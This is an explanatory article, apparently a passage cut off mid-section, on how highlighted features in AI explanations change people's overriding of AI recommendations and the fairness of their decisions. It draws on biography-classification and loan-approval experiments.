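# How Task-Relevant and Task-Irrelevant Features in Explanations Change Reliance on AI Advice

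## Reliance, explanations and what makes a feature relevant

In AI-assisted decision-making, a person sees an AI system's recommendation and then decides whether to accept or reject it. Recruiters work this way when they search for candidates online, and so do judges in parts of the United States when they decide on bail. The system may also show an explanation, usually a display of the inputs that most influenced its recommendation. People accept advice more readily when it appears to rest on someone's work history than when it appears to rest on the person's gender. Experiments have reached different results on whether this reaction helps people catch the system's mistakes.

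A recruiter wants to advertise a university post and has only short biographies from the web to go by. One describes a woman who may be a professor or a schoolteacher, and the recruiter has to decide which. An AI system recommends "teacher" and highlights words in the biography. "Students" is orange because it counts towards teacher, "research" is blue because it counts towards professor, and a stronger colour means a heavier weight. If the woman is a professor and the recruiter accepts the advice, she never sees the advertisement. If the system makes the same recommendation but highlights "she" and "husband" instead, the recruiter may well hesitate. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2024) reports an experiment built on this contrast, which the next section describes.

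### Trust and reliance

Reliance is the behaviour of following a recommendation rather than overriding it. Trust is an attitude towards the whole system that builds up over time. The two often don't match. A recruiter who is short of time may accept advice from a system she distrusts, or she may override a system she thinks well of because she is sure of her own judgement. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) adds that some users trust a system highly only because it tends to agree with them. A trust questionnaire is therefore a poor substitute for counting how often people followed or overrode recommendations.

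Such a count has four cells, because the recommendation is right or wrong and the person adheres or overrides.

| | Person adheres | Person overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **AI correct** | Correct adherence | Under-reliance (detrimental overriding) |
| **AI incorrect** | Over-reliance (detrimental adherence) | Corrective override |

The accuracy of the final decisions is the share of correct adherence plus the share of corrective overrides. Schoeffer and colleagues prefer the terms in brackets because "over-reliance" can also mean trusting the AI too much in general. Here it always refers to a single decision.

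Appropriate reliance means staying in the two good cells, top left and bottom right. Researchers agree on that much and then measure it in different ways. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and found three conventions. Ten of the studies look only at the final decision, as the table above does. Ten others use a scheme that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, in which the person first decides alone, then sees the advice, and then may revise. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, who used it for a disease-screening tool, explain why the initial decision is needed. If the person already thought "teacher" and the system recommends "teacher", nobody can tell whether the final "teacher" owes anything to the advice. The scheme therefore drops all such cases and computes two ratios from the disagreements:

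- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI right, the share in which the person switched. Six switches in ten such cases give 0.6.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was right at first and the AI wrong, the share in which the person held firm.

Both would equal 1 for a perfect user. The remaining two studies examine whether the technology's influence on the decision helped or harmed, and their terms can mislead. When a person starts out wrong and switches to correct advice, the final-decision convention calls this "appropriate reliance", Schemmer's scheme calls it "correct AI reliance", and these two studies call it "beneficial over-reliance". So a figure for over-reliance in one paper may describe behaviour that another paper counts as a success.

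In the biography experiment, participants saw the recommendation from the start, so "adherence" there means only that their final answer matched the advice. Some of those matches are coincidental. The groups can still be compared because participants were assigned at random to see different highlights, so coincidental matches should be about as common in each group.

### Where the highlights come from

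A feature-based explanation shows which inputs most influenced a single prediction. The coloured words come from LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) designed in *Why Should I Trust You?* to work with any classifier, even one whose inner workings can't be inspected.

1. List the words that the biography contains.
2. Make many damaged copies by deleting words at random.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record its probability for "professor".
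4. Give each copy a weight according to its closeness to the original, so that lightly damaged copies count most.
5. Fit a simple model that predicts those probabilities from the presence or absence of a handful of words.

If the probability of "professor" drops by about 0.2 whenever "research" is missing, "research" receives a weight of about 0.2 in the simple model and a strong blue on the screen. In symbols, *f* is the classifier, *g* the simple model, *z* a damaged copy, *z′* its list of present and absent words, and π(*z*) the closeness weight. LIME looks for the *g* that makes this sum small while using no more than a fixed number of words:

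Σ π(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z′*))²

The closeness weight is exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is the distance between the copy and the original and σ sets how fast the weight falls off. The result describes the classifier near this one biography and may be wrong elsewhere. Ribeiro and colleagues also concede that a classifier may have no faithful explanation of this simple form if it behaves very irregularly even close to the case at hand.

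Some classifiers can be explained without such an approximation. Logistic regression adds up weighted inputs and turns the sum into a probability, so its weights can be shown directly. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) did this for loans. Participants judged whether an applicant would repay on time, using a bar chart with blue bars for inputs that pointed to timely repayment and red bars for those that pointed to late repayment. Each bar's length was the input's weight, or the weight times the value for numeric inputs.

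Both displays show what pushed the prediction one way or the other. Neither indicates whether the recommendation is right, because wrong predictions have influential words too. To judge the advice from the highlights, a person needs some view of which inputs should count.

### Three properties of a feature

That view tends to conflate three properties a feature can have. It may *predict* the outcome, meaning that knowing it improves a guess. People may *accept it as bearing on the task*. It may also be *associated with a sensitive attribute* such as gender. Researchers can use data to test for prediction and association, but acceptance depends on what people think. The following cases combine these properties differently.

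| Feature and task | Predicts the outcome? | Accepted as bearing on the task? | Associated with gender? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "research" (professor or teacher) | Yes | Yes | Weakly |
| "she" (professor or teacher) | Somewhat | Mostly not | By definition |
| "dance" (professor or teacher) | Jointly with other gendered words | Open to dispute | Strongly |
| Women's college (loan repaid on time) | Yes, in the data used | Open to dispute | Very strongly |
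| "Posting" (Christianity or atheism) | Yes, in the training data | No | No |

The word "research" is easy to classify. Schoeffer and colleagues called a word task-relevant if, for both men and women, it appeared more often in the biographies of professors or teachers than in those of any of 26 other occupations. The 543 words that qualified include "faculty", "kindergarten" and "phd". These words are still faintly linked with gender, because 55% of the professors in the collection are men and 60% of the teachers are women. A word typical of professors will therefore tend to occur somewhat more often in men's biographies.

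The same percentages show that "she" helps predict occupation. In a set with equal numbers of professors and teachers, guessing "teacher" for "she" and "professor" for "he" would be right nearly 58% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Most people would still refuse to use this rule to decide anyone's occupation.

"Dance" is harder to classify as task-relevant or task-irrelevant. To find gendered words, the researchers trained a model to predict a person's gender from their biography and kept the 5% of words with the largest weights. The resulting 214 words include pronouns, "husband" and "wife", but also "dance", "art" and "engineering". A biography may mention dance because the person teaches it, so a reader could reasonably treat the word as evidence about the person's job.

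Attending a women's college is a proxy feature, meaning a non-sensitive attribute that correlates with a sensitive one, in this case gender. Goyal and colleagues took real loan records from the lending site Prosper and added an invented gender and university to each. They assigned genders so that women had two on-time loans for every three late ones, and reversed the ratio for men. Attending a women's college therefore predicts lateness only because it indicates that the borrower is a woman. Its correlation with gender was at least 0.27 in absolute value, compared with at most 0.014 for any other numerical input. Readers of a profile can see the connection only if they know which colleges admit only women, and they may not be able to tell from the name.

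Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94% of test messages. LIME then showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The word is unrelated to both religion and gender, so it is task-irrelevant without being sensitive, and the two labels need to stay separate.

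### Task-irrelevant does not mean uninformative

People reject a feature as task-irrelevant for two reasons, both of which can apply even when the feature helps with prediction. The first is that the feature has no causal link to the outcome. For example, nothing about atheism makes people write the word "Posting", so the pattern is an accident of where the messages came from and will probably fail on messages from elsewhere. The second is that using the feature is not legitimate. United States law bars lenders from considering gender in loan decisions, whether or not gender predicts repayment.

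In the biography experiment, the classifier that used only task-relevant words reached an F1 score of 0.87 (F1 combines the share of its "professor" labels that are correct with the share of professors it finds, and a perfect score is 1). The classifier that used only gendered words scored 0.77, so those words were less predictive but still useful. Gender alone cannot explain that score, because the pronoun rule above would score below 0.6 for either occupation. Words such as "dance" and "engineering" evidently indicate something about a person's work apart from their link with gender. People who override the advice because gendered words are highlighted may therefore reject correct advice. A later section discusses whether a sensitive feature is still a good reason to override.

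Relevance is a judgement, so people can disagree about it. Grgić-Hlača, Redmiles and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, surveyed 576 people about ten inputs to COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of crime for American courts. When people in a pilot survey explained why they considered an input fair or unfair, 74% of their answers mentioned relevance, more than any other reason. Respondents to the main survey judged separately whether each input was relevant to a bail decision, whether it could cause a defendant to breach bail, and whether belonging to a legally protected group could cause the input. They agreed fairly well about the relevance of some inputs, scoring above 0.5 on a scale from 0 (answers evenly spread) to 1 (unanimity). Their agreement on whether group membership could cause an input stayed below 0.2 for all ten.

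None of the ten inputs was itself a sensitive attribute, but 71% of the 196 respondents from the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk said it was unfair to use a defendant's education and behaviour at school. They split almost evenly on personality, with 46% calling its use fair and 44% unfair. An experimenter who labels features "task-relevant" is therefore guessing what participants consider relevant, and some participants will disagree.

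### What a decision-maker can be sensitive to

A person working with an AI system can be sensitive to the case, to the explanation or to whether the advice is correct. A recruiter who sees "kindergarten" in a biography and answers "teacher" is sensitive to the case, and would be without the system. If her answer changes when different words are highlighted in the same biography, with the same recommendation, she is sensitive to the explanation. An experimenter can test this by changing only the highlights. She is sensitive to correctness if she overrides wrong recommendations more often than right ones. She can't see whether a recommendation is correct when she decides, so this sensitivity must come from something else she notices or knows.

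An explanation can strongly change how often people override an AI without changing how well they tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Suppose 10 of 20 recommendations are right, and the recruiter overrides two of the right ones and two of the wrong ones. She makes 8 + 2 = 10 correct decisions. If gendered highlights then alarm her and she overrides five of each, she makes 5 + 5 = 10 correct decisions. Her overrides have risen from 4 to 10, but she still overrides right and wrong recommendations equally often.

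People's accuracy can improve even if they get no better at telling right advice from wrong. If the system is right 16 times out of 20, someone whom the explanations persuade to accept all its advice will be 80% accurate. To show that explanations help people rely on advice appropriately, researchers have to compare how often people override wrong advice with how often they override right advice.

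### Two measures of fairness

Changes in reliance also alter how mistakes and favourable decisions fall on different groups. Error-rate disparity is the absolute difference between two groups in how often their members are misclassified in a given direction. For teachers whom the final decision wrongly labels professors, it is

| *FT*(women) − *FT*(men) |

where *FT* is the share of a group's teachers who receive the wrong label. When the participants of Schoeffer and colleagues saw recommendations without highlights, they labelled 58.9% of the men who were teachers as professors, and 39.9% of the women. The disparity is 19.0 percentage points. Professors wrongly labelled teachers have a disparity of their own. Since the measure is only a gap, it would also shrink to zero if people misjudged women teachers as often as men, with more mistakes overall.

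Demographic parity compares rates of favourable decisions, whether or not those decisions are correct. Goyal and colleagues compute it as the acceptance rate for women divided by the acceptance rate for men, so 1 means equal rates and a higher figure favours women. Their loan model approved 40% of the women and 60% of the men, a ratio of 0.67. In American anti-discrimination practice, a ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of adverse impact. Each participant judged five women and five men at a time, so the model's ratio came from approving two women and three men, and approving one more woman would have raised it to 1.

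The two measures can disagree because demographic parity ignores whether decisions are correct. Sorting every biography in the collection correctly would give an error-rate disparity of zero but a parity ratio of about 0.93, because roughly 91% of the men are professors and only about 85% of the women are. The biography experiment reports error-rate disparity and the loan experiment reports demographic parity, so a gain in one cannot be compared directly with a loss in the other.

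## An experiment with gendered and task-relevant words

Changing only the highlights is difficult with real classifiers, because classifiers that use different words usually give different advice. Schoeffer and colleagues trained one classifier on task-relevant words and another on gendered words, then picked 14 biographies on which the two agreed. Every participant read these 14 biographies and received the same recommendations. A third of the participants saw task-relevant words highlighted, a third saw gendered words highlighted, and the rest saw no highlights.

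### The biographies

The biographies come from BIOS, a public dataset of about 400,000 short biographies covering 28 occupations. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues built it for *Bias in Bios* (2019) from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. They recorded each person's occupation and inferred their gender from the pronouns. The dataset contains only biographies that use "she" or "he", so non-binary people are missing from it.

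In the same paper they showed how this task can harm people. Occupation classifiers made mistakes about men and women at different rates, and the difference was related to the gender balance of the occupation. For example, most surgeons are men, and the classifiers misclassified women surgeons significantly more often than men surgeons. Professors and teachers showed similar disparities. The disparities remained when pronouns and other explicit signs of gender were withheld from the classifier. A recruiter who used such a classifier to decide who sees an advertisement for surgeons would miss women more often than men.

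Of the 134,436 biographies of professors and teachers in BIOS, 118,215 belong to professors. A classifier trained on all of them could score well by always predicting "professor". Schoeffer and colleagues therefore kept all 16,221 teachers and drew an equal number of professors at random, preserving the share of women among them. They trained the classifiers on half of these biographies and set the other half aside for the experiment.

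### Two classifiers with no words in common

Both classifiers are logistic regressions. The researchers chose this simple model so that the LIME highlights would be faithful to it. They started with the 5,000 most frequent words, excluding stop words, and selected the 543 task-relevant and 214 gendered words described in the previous section.

To find the gendered words, the researchers had to separate gender from occupation. Most teachers in the dataset are women, so a word typical only of teachers would look typical of women. They therefore sampled 6,440 biographies from each of the four combinations of gender and occupation, matching the size of the smallest group, male teachers. They chose the 5% cut-off to exclude accidental associations, such as one between gender and the word "towards".

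A gendered word such as "engineering" can be reasonable evidence about a person's job and still miss the task-relevant list, because a word is excluded if it appears more often in biographies from even one of the 26 other occupations than in those of professors and teachers. By contrast, *Social Norm Bias* (2021), another study of gendered words in occupation classifiers, treats "computer" as relevant to one occupation despite the word's association with gender, and leaves relevant words out of its measure of gender norms. It counts about 40% of the words as task-irrelevant for each occupation. Participants in the gendered condition of the biography experiment may have seen some words they found objectionable and others they found sensible, which would make the contrast between the conditions weaker than the labels suggest.

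### The fourteen cases

The researchers selected biographies of 50 to 100 words for which the two classifiers gave the same answer with similar confidence. To avoid easy cases, they excluded any biography for which either classifier was more than 80% confident. This left 690 of the 16,221. They then discarded biographies that were trivial, misspelled or full of jargon, and those in which one display would highlight many more words than the other. They rated the remaining 38 separately and chose 14 by majority vote.

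| Person | True occupation | AI recommends | AI correct? | Number of biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | Teacher | Teacher | Yes | 3 |
| Woman | Professor | Teacher | No | 3 |
| Man | Professor | Professor | Yes | 3 |
| Man | Teacher | Professor | No | 3 |
| Woman | Professor | Professor | Yes | 1 |
| Man | Teacher | Teacher | Yes | 1 |

In 12 of the cases, the AI recommends "teacher" for every woman and "professor" for every man, and it is wrong half the time. The researchers added the other two so that participants would not conclude that the AI decides by gender alone. They always showed these two among the first five biographies, because other research had found that people rely less on a system that makes many mistakes early on. No case contains the reverse mistakes, such as recommending "professor" for a woman who is a teacher, because the researchers wanted to study the errors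 that a biased classifier is most likely to make.

This selection made the AI look much worse than it was. It was right in 8 of the 14 cases, whereas the two classifiers had F1 scores of 0.87 and 0.77 on biographies in general.

The researchers recruited the 600 participants through Prolific, an online platform for paid research. All were adults fluent in English, and about half were women. They earned about £10.58 an hour plus 5p for each correct answer. Before starting, they wrote down how they understood the difference between a professor and a teacher, and afterwards they reported what information they had used. The researchers found no sign that people in different conditions understood the distinction differently.

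After finishing the task, participants who had seen highlights also rated three statements from 1 to 5: the AI's procedures are free of bias, its procedures uphold ethical and moral standards, and it is fair for the AI to consider the highlighted words. Each participant's fairness rating is the average of the three.

### Accuracy, overrides and fairness ratings

An earlier version of the paper, which Schoeffer and colleagues presented at a conference in 2023, prints most of the values behind the charts.

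| | No highlights | Task-relevant words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Recommendations overridden | 40.4% | 39.0% | 43.5% |
| Corrective overrides, as a share of all decisions | 25.0% | 23.0% | 25.7% |
| Under-reliance, as a share of all decisions | 15.5% | 16.0% | 17.8% |
| Average fairness rating (1 to 5) | Not asked | 3.53 | 2.54 |

Accuracy hardly differed between the conditions (p = 0.260, where p is the probability of differences at least this large if the highlights had no effect). But people who saw gendered words overrode 43.5% of the recommendations, compared with 39.0% among those who saw task-relevant words (p = 0.005). They also rated the AI about one point less fair on the five-point scale, a gap roughly equal to the standard deviation within each condition.

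These percentages are consistent only with the 12 biographies that follow the stereotype, although Schoeffer and colleagues describe them as shares of all 14. Without highlights, participants followed correct recommendations in 34.5% of decisions and overrode correct ones in 15.5%, so recommendations were correct in 50% of decisions. That matches the 12 biographies, which have 6 correct and 6 incorrect recommendations, whereas the figure across all 14 would be 57%. The calculations below therefore use the 12 biographies.

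Participants could distinguish good advice from bad to some extent. Those who saw no highlights overrode about 50% of the wrong recommendations and 31% of the right ones, a difference of 19 points. They presumably did this by reading the biographies, since they had nothing else to judge the advice by. With task-relevant words highlighted, the figures were 46% and 32%, and with gendered words they were 52% and 36%, so the differences were smaller, at 14 and 16 points. Neither set of highlights helped participants override the AI more selectively when it was wrong.

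### Why more overrides need not change accuracy

The accuracy of the final decisions depends on the quality of the advice and on which recommendations people override. Let *a* be the share of recommendations that are correct, *c* the share of wrong recommendations that the person overrides, and *u* the share of right recommendations that the person overrides. Then

accuracy = *a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

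The first term counts correct adherence and the second counts corrective overrides. In 2023, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues worked out the consequences of this relationship in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. In their example, an AI is right in 7 of 10 cases and a person follows 7 of its recommendations. Every final decision is correct if the three overrides fall on the AI's three mistakes, but only 40% are correct if they all fall on correct recommendations. A person who cannot tell good advice from bad would follow 70% of each, for an expected accuracy of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%.

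More generally, suppose a person follows a share *A* of the recommendations regardless of whether they are correct. The expected accuracy is

(1 − *a*) + (2*a* − 1)*A*

When the AI is right more than half the time, 2*a* − 1 is positive, so accuracy rises with *A* even if people have learned nothing about the AI's mistakes.

The 2023 analysis assumes that *a* is greater than 50%. In the 12 cases of the biography experiment it is exactly 50%, so 2*a* − 1 is zero and blind changes in adherence have no effect on expected accuracy. The general formula becomes

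accuracy = ½ + (*c* − *u*)/2

Only the difference between the two override rates matters. For participants without highlights, the difference was 19 percentage points, and adding half of that to 50% gives the observed 59.5%.

If alarming highlights had raised these participants' override rate by ten percentage points for every kind of recommendation, overrides would have risen from about 40% to 50%, but accuracy would have stayed at 59.5%. The average participant would have made 0.6 more mistakes and 0.6 more corrections, which cancel out, as they did for the recruiter in the previous section. This calculation uses the published rates but is not in the paper.

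With *a* at 50%, highlights can change accuracy only by changing how well people tell right recommendations from wrong ones. The similar accuracy in the three conditions is therefore evidence about that ability, not about whether highlights change reliance. With about 200 people per condition and the reported standard deviations of 13 to 14 points, a rough 95% confidence interval for the effect on accuracy runs from −4.2 to +1.2 points for gendered highlights and from −5.2 to +0.1 points for task-relevant highlights. On these biographies, a benefit of more than about one point is unlikely, but a loss of several points remains possible.

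Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that two explanations can result in similar accuracy but shift reliance in opposite directions. In the biography experiment, comparing only the accuracy figures of 56.9% and 58.0% would miss the 4.5-point gap in overrides.

If the AI were right 87% of the time, blindly overriding another ten percentage points of its recommendations would lower expected accuracy by 7.4 points. People can also override so often that they cannot outperform the AI, however well they choose which recommendations to override. In the 2023 analysis, this limit is an adherence of 2*a* − 1, which is 74% for a system that is right 87% of the time. The participants in the biography experiment followed only about 60% of the recommendations. They did better than the AI on the 12 cases, but only because the researchers had selected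 the cases so that the AI was wrong on half of them. If they had treated an 87% accurate system in the same way, they would certainly have done worse than the system alone.

### What happened to the error gaps

Schoeffer and colleagues call it a promotion when someone labels a teacher as a professor, and a demotion when someone labels a professor as a teacher. The terms are based on the assumption that professors have higher social status. The table gives the share of recommendations that participants overrode in each kind of case.

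| Biographies | AI recommends | No highlights | Task-relevant words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women who teach | Teacher (correct) | 39.9% | 47.1% | 44.2% |
| Women professors | Teacher (wrong) | 58.7% | 58.9% | 63.4% |
| Men who teach | Professor (wrong) | 41.1% | 33.0% | 39.6% |
| Men professors | Professor (correct) | 21.9% | 17.0% | 26.9% |

Participants made an error when they followed a wrong recommendation or overrode a right one, so the errors follow from these rates. Without highlights, the gap in promotions was 19.0 points, as calculated in the previous section. Participants demoted 41.3% of the women professors and 21.9% of the men professors, a gap of 19.3 points when calculated before rounding.

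With gendered words, the gap in demotions fell to 9.7 points. Participants demoted fewer women professors (36.6%) but more men professors (26.9%). About half of the apparent gain in fairness came from these additional mistakes about men. The gap in promotions fell less, to 16.2 points.

Both gaps widened with task-relevant words, to 24.1 points for demotions and 19.9 for promotions. The 0.9-point increase in the promotion gap is negligible. The demotion gap widened because participants demoted fewer men and almost exactly as many women as before.

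With the hypothetical ten-point rise in overrides, participants would demote 31.3% of the women professors instead of 41.3%, and 31.9% of the men instead of 21.9%. The gap in demotions would shrink from 19.3 points to about 0.7, the gap in promotions would shrink from 19.0 points to about 1.0, and both would reverse direction. By this measure the decisions would be almost perfectly fair, even though participants would be no better at recognising wrong recommendations.

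This happens because of how the researchers selected the cases. The AI recommends "professor" for all the men and "teacher" for all the women, so following it every time would mean promoting all the men who teach and none of the women. Each gap would be 100 points. Overrides reduce the gaps whether or not they are correct, and the average of the two gaps is always

100 − 2 × (percentage of recommendations overridden)

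where a negative result means that the gap has reversed. An override rate of 40.4% gives 19.2 points, 39.0% gives 22.0, and 43.5% gives 13.0. These match the averages of the published gaps. In this experiment accuracy depends on the difference between *c* and *u*, while the average gap depends on their sum.

The narrower gaps are therefore not a separate finding from the greater number of overrides. Each participant's average gap carries the same information as their override rate, so the difference in average gap between gendered and task-relevant highlights has the same p-value of 0.005 as the difference in overrides. If the advice followed gender less rigidly, extra overrides would reduce the gaps less. Participants who overrode more than half of the recommendations would reopen the gaps in the opposite direction.

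Schoeffer and colleagues say that the errors only shifted from some people to others. Because error gaps can shrink in this way, they conclude that scores on a fairness measure can improve without appropriate reliance, and that a better score does not prove that people are correcting the AI's mistakes. De-Arteaga makes a stronger claim in *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas summary, where she tells Gallaga that the explanations do not "lead humans to make better quality decisions or fairer decisions". The error gaps did narrow with gendered highlights, so her claim is true only if a fairer decision means catching more of the mistakes that harm a group.

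### How firm the comparisons are

The difference in overrides between gendered and task-relevant words is the most secure behavioural result. On women's biographies, participants overrode 53.8% of the recommendations with gendered words and 53.0% with task-relevant words. On men's biographies, the figures were about 33% and 25%. Surprisingly, nearly all of the difference came from participants who saw gendered words and refused to accept that a man was a professor, rather than from participants defending women whom a sexist algorithm had called teachers.

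That picture fits the comparison with no highlights better, but the evidence there is weaker. Highlighting gendered words raised overrides from 40.4% to 43.5% (p = 0.082). The only clear increase was in under-reliance, from 15.5% to 17.8% of decisions (p = 0.012), while corrective overrides rose by less than a percentage point (p = 0.485). About three quarters of the additional overrides therefore rejected correct recommendations. The changes behind the smaller gap in demotions had p-values of 0.083 for women and 0.078 for men. Schoeffer and colleagues call such results "marginally" significant and acknowledge their lower evidential value.

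It is even less certain whether task-relevant words make people accept more advice than they would without any explanation. Total overrides fell by 1.4 points (p = 0.307) and corrective overrides by 2.0 points (p = 0.097). Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl described corrective overrides as "significantly lower" in a February 2023 preprint of *On Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, but changed "significantly" to "marginally" in the final paper.

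The small overall change combines larger changes in opposite directions. With task-relevant highlights, participants overrode fewer recommendations for men, both when the AI was wrong (p = 0.011) and when it was right (p = 0.047), but they overrode more correct recommendations for women who teach (p = 0.013). Schoeffer and colleagues interpret the behaviour in this condition as reinforcing stereotypes. That fits the results for men, but participants also labelled more women as professors, which went against both the stereotype and the AI's recommendations.

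Another interpretation, which fits all four kinds of case, is that task-relevant highlights made people more inclined to answer "professor" about anyone. Colouring words such as "research" and "faculty" might draw attention to the academic parts of a biography. The share of "professor" answers was 58.9% without highlights, 60.3% with gendered words and 64.0% with task-relevant words. In all 12 cases, the AI recommended "professor" for men and not for women, so a "professor" answer counts as adherence for a man and as an override for a woman. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish a general tendency to answer "professor" from a change in how people regard the AI.

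The same problem affects the error gaps that appeared even without highlights. Participants may have promoted more men than women because they followed the AI, because they held the stereotype themselves, or because the chosen biographies of men happened to sound more academic. Schoeffer and colleagues used the two remaining cases to try to separate gender from the recommendation. Participants overrode the correct recommendation "teacher" for a man much more often than the correct recommendation "professor" for a woman. The researchers infer that people are more reluctant to call someone a teacher than a professor, regardless of gender. This is plausible but rests on a single biography of each kind.

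Fourteen biographies are a small sample. The 600 participants make it possible to generalise to other people, but each of the four main kinds of case contains only three biographies, and three different ones could produce a different pattern. The published results also contain 14 distinct comparisons of overrides against the condition without highlights. A strict correction for that many tests would require p-values below about 0.0036, and the smallest is 0.011. Such a correction is conservative when the tests overlap as much as these do, but the separate findings for men and women are still better treated as patterns for a replication to check.

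### Do people override because they think the AI is unfair?

Participants who rated the AI as less fair overrode it more often. Those with the lowest ratings overrode 52% of the recommendations on average, and those with the highest ratings overrode 31%. The association is strong (p ≈ 10⁻¹¹) and appears with both kinds of highlights. In the gendered condition, corrective overrides and under-reliance rose at about the same rate as ratings fell. A low rating therefore predicted how often someone would override the AI, but not whether those overrides were correct.

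The kind of highlight was randomly assigned, so the experiment shows that it changed both the fairness ratings and the overrides. It does not show that the ratings, or the opinions behind them, caused the overrides. Gendered words may lead people to override the AI by making it seem unfair, but Gallaga states this explanation as a fact, writing that participants overrode more "because the humans suspected gender bias".

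The effect sizes are at least compatible with that account. Overrides fell by 21 points between the lowest and highest fairness ratings, which are four points apart on the scale, or by roughly 5 points for each point of fairness. The two conditions differed by about one point in fairness and 4.5 points in overrides. If the slope were causal, the difference in perceived fairness could explain the entire difference in overrides.

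The slope may have other causes, however. Participants gave their ratings after the task, and someone who has just rejected half of a system's recommendations may call it unfair to justify rejecting them. People who distrust algorithms in general may both override more and give lower ratings, whichever words they see. The difference in ratings between the two conditions is harder to explain by either cause. Overrides differed by only 4.5 points, which is little to account for a difference of a whole point on a five-point scale, and the third statement was directly about the highlighted words.

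Schoeffer and colleagues asked for ratings at the end because questions about bias might have changed how people treated the recommendations. This made sense if the main aim was to observe reliance, but it leaves open whether fairness perceptions affected overrides or the other way around. They generally write that perceptions "relate to" or "are associated with" overrides, but they also say that fairness perceptions have a mediating role and suggest that perceived unfairness makes people avoid AI advice. They connect this suggestion with research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice after seeing it make a mistake. They speculate that gendered highlights led to more overrides because the highlights make it easy to see that the system uses sensitive information. Some participants in the gendered condition considered the AI fair, and the researchers leave the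 reasons for future work.

### Highlights that never varied

Each participant saw only one kind of highlight. A real classifier with access to all the words might rely on "research" in one biography, "she" in another and both in a third. A recruiter using it could become suspicious of some recommendations and accept others.

In the gendered condition, gendered words were highlighted whether the recommendation was right or wrong. This matters for the finding that highlights did not help people recognise mistakes, because participants could not use the presence of gendered words to decide which of the 14 recommendations to reject. At most, the particular words or the strength of the colours could have helped. If a classifier were more often wrong when it relied on gendered words, people could catch more of its mistakes by overriding only those recommendations, but the experiment did not give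 participants that opportunity.

Schoeffer and colleagues defend showing each person only one kind of highlight because one fairness rating at the end was then enough. To study mixed highlights, they would have wanted a rating for every biography, and people might then have adjusted their decisions to match their ratings, or their ratings to match their decisions. They also argue that mixed highlights would not solve the underlying problem. Reliance would still depend on whether sensitive features appear in the explanation, which is an unreliable guide to fairness because a system can be unfair without using gender, or fair while using it. This argument, which a later section takes up, works better as a reply about fairness than about accuracy, since some classifiers may make more mistakes when they rely on gendered words and others may not.

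The researchers also had no group that worked without AI advice, and they did not ask participants for an initial decision, so we cannot tell whether the recommendations helped or hurt compared with reading the biographies alone. In the 2025 paper, Schoeffer and colleagues give two reasons for studying decisions in which people see the advice from the start. Many real decision-makers never record an independent judgement first, and those who do may stick to it. These are reasons not to ask each participant to decide twice, but the researchers could still have included a separate group without advice, which would have shown how many of the errors about men and women came from the participants themselves.

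Finally, the participants were lay people who could lose at most 70p in bonuses by answering badly. Professional recruiters know more about biographies and have more at stake. Schoeffer and colleagues present the experiment as an example of how unreliable feature-based explanations can be, and do not claim that the effects will occur in every setting. They ask other researchers to repeat the measurements with other tasks and kinds of explanation.

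## Experiments with direct and indirect gender bias in loans and housing

Participants in the gendered condition of the biography experiment saw only gendered words highlighted. Most real explanations are more mixed. For example, a chart that explains a loan prediction may show gender as one bar among several, next to the size of the loan and the applicant's job. A model without access to gender may still disadvantage women through a proxy feature, and the chart won't show gender. Goyal and colleagues studied both situations. Participants noticed the bias only when the chart showed gender, but in both situations, those who saw a chart approved fewer women than those who didn't.

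### The loan experiment

Goyal and colleagues call a bias direct when the model uses gender, and indirect when it uses a proxy for gender, in this case the applicant's university. For each kind of bias, they trained a logistic regression on 14 features of real loans plus one invented feature, gender for direct bias and university for indirect bias. Participants saw the invented feature, but never gender and university together, along with five of the real features: the loan's amount and purpose, and the applicant's occupation, employment status and state.

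The researchers recruited 369 people in the United States through Prolific and analysed the answers of 350, after removing those who failed more than one attention check. The session ran in this order:

1. Participants answered questions about their trust in AI generally and worked through a tutorial.
2. They judged ten applicants, each with the model's prediction. Some also saw a bar chart of the features behind it.
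3. They rated the system's fairness across genders and gave their reasons for disagreeing with it.
4. They read a disclosure about the model's bias.
5. They judged ten more applicants and answered the survey again.

| Invented feature | Bar charts | Disclosure after the first ten applicants | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | No | Bias | 51 |
| Gender | Yes | Bias | 68 |
| University | No | Bias | 45 |
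| University | No | Bias and correlation | 48 |
| University | Yes | Bias | 69 |
| University | Yes | Bias and correlation | 69 |

In each set of ten, the model approved two of the five women and three of the five men, so its parity ratio was 0.67. Participants answered on a five-point scale from "definitely late" to "definitely complete". Goyal and colleagues counted the top two answers as approvals, the bottom two as rejections, and "neutral" as agreement with the model. For example, a neutral answer about a woman whom the model expected to pay late counted as a rejection.

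The bias disclosure told participants that the model had approved women at about 65% of the rate for men, and that the ratio should be at least 80%. The correlation disclosure added a chart of the colleges, ordered from most associated with women to most associated with men. Participants who judged university profiles without this chart instead read a general warning, with the example of a hiring system that uses zip codes as a stand-in for race. Participants saw no mention of fairness before the first survey, so their first ten decisions show how people act without being asked to look for bias.

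### Seeing the bias and following it anyway

The effect of the charts comes from comparing groups with and without them on the first ten applicants. An asterisk marks results below the researchers' significance threshold of p = 0.0175, which corrects for the number of tests.

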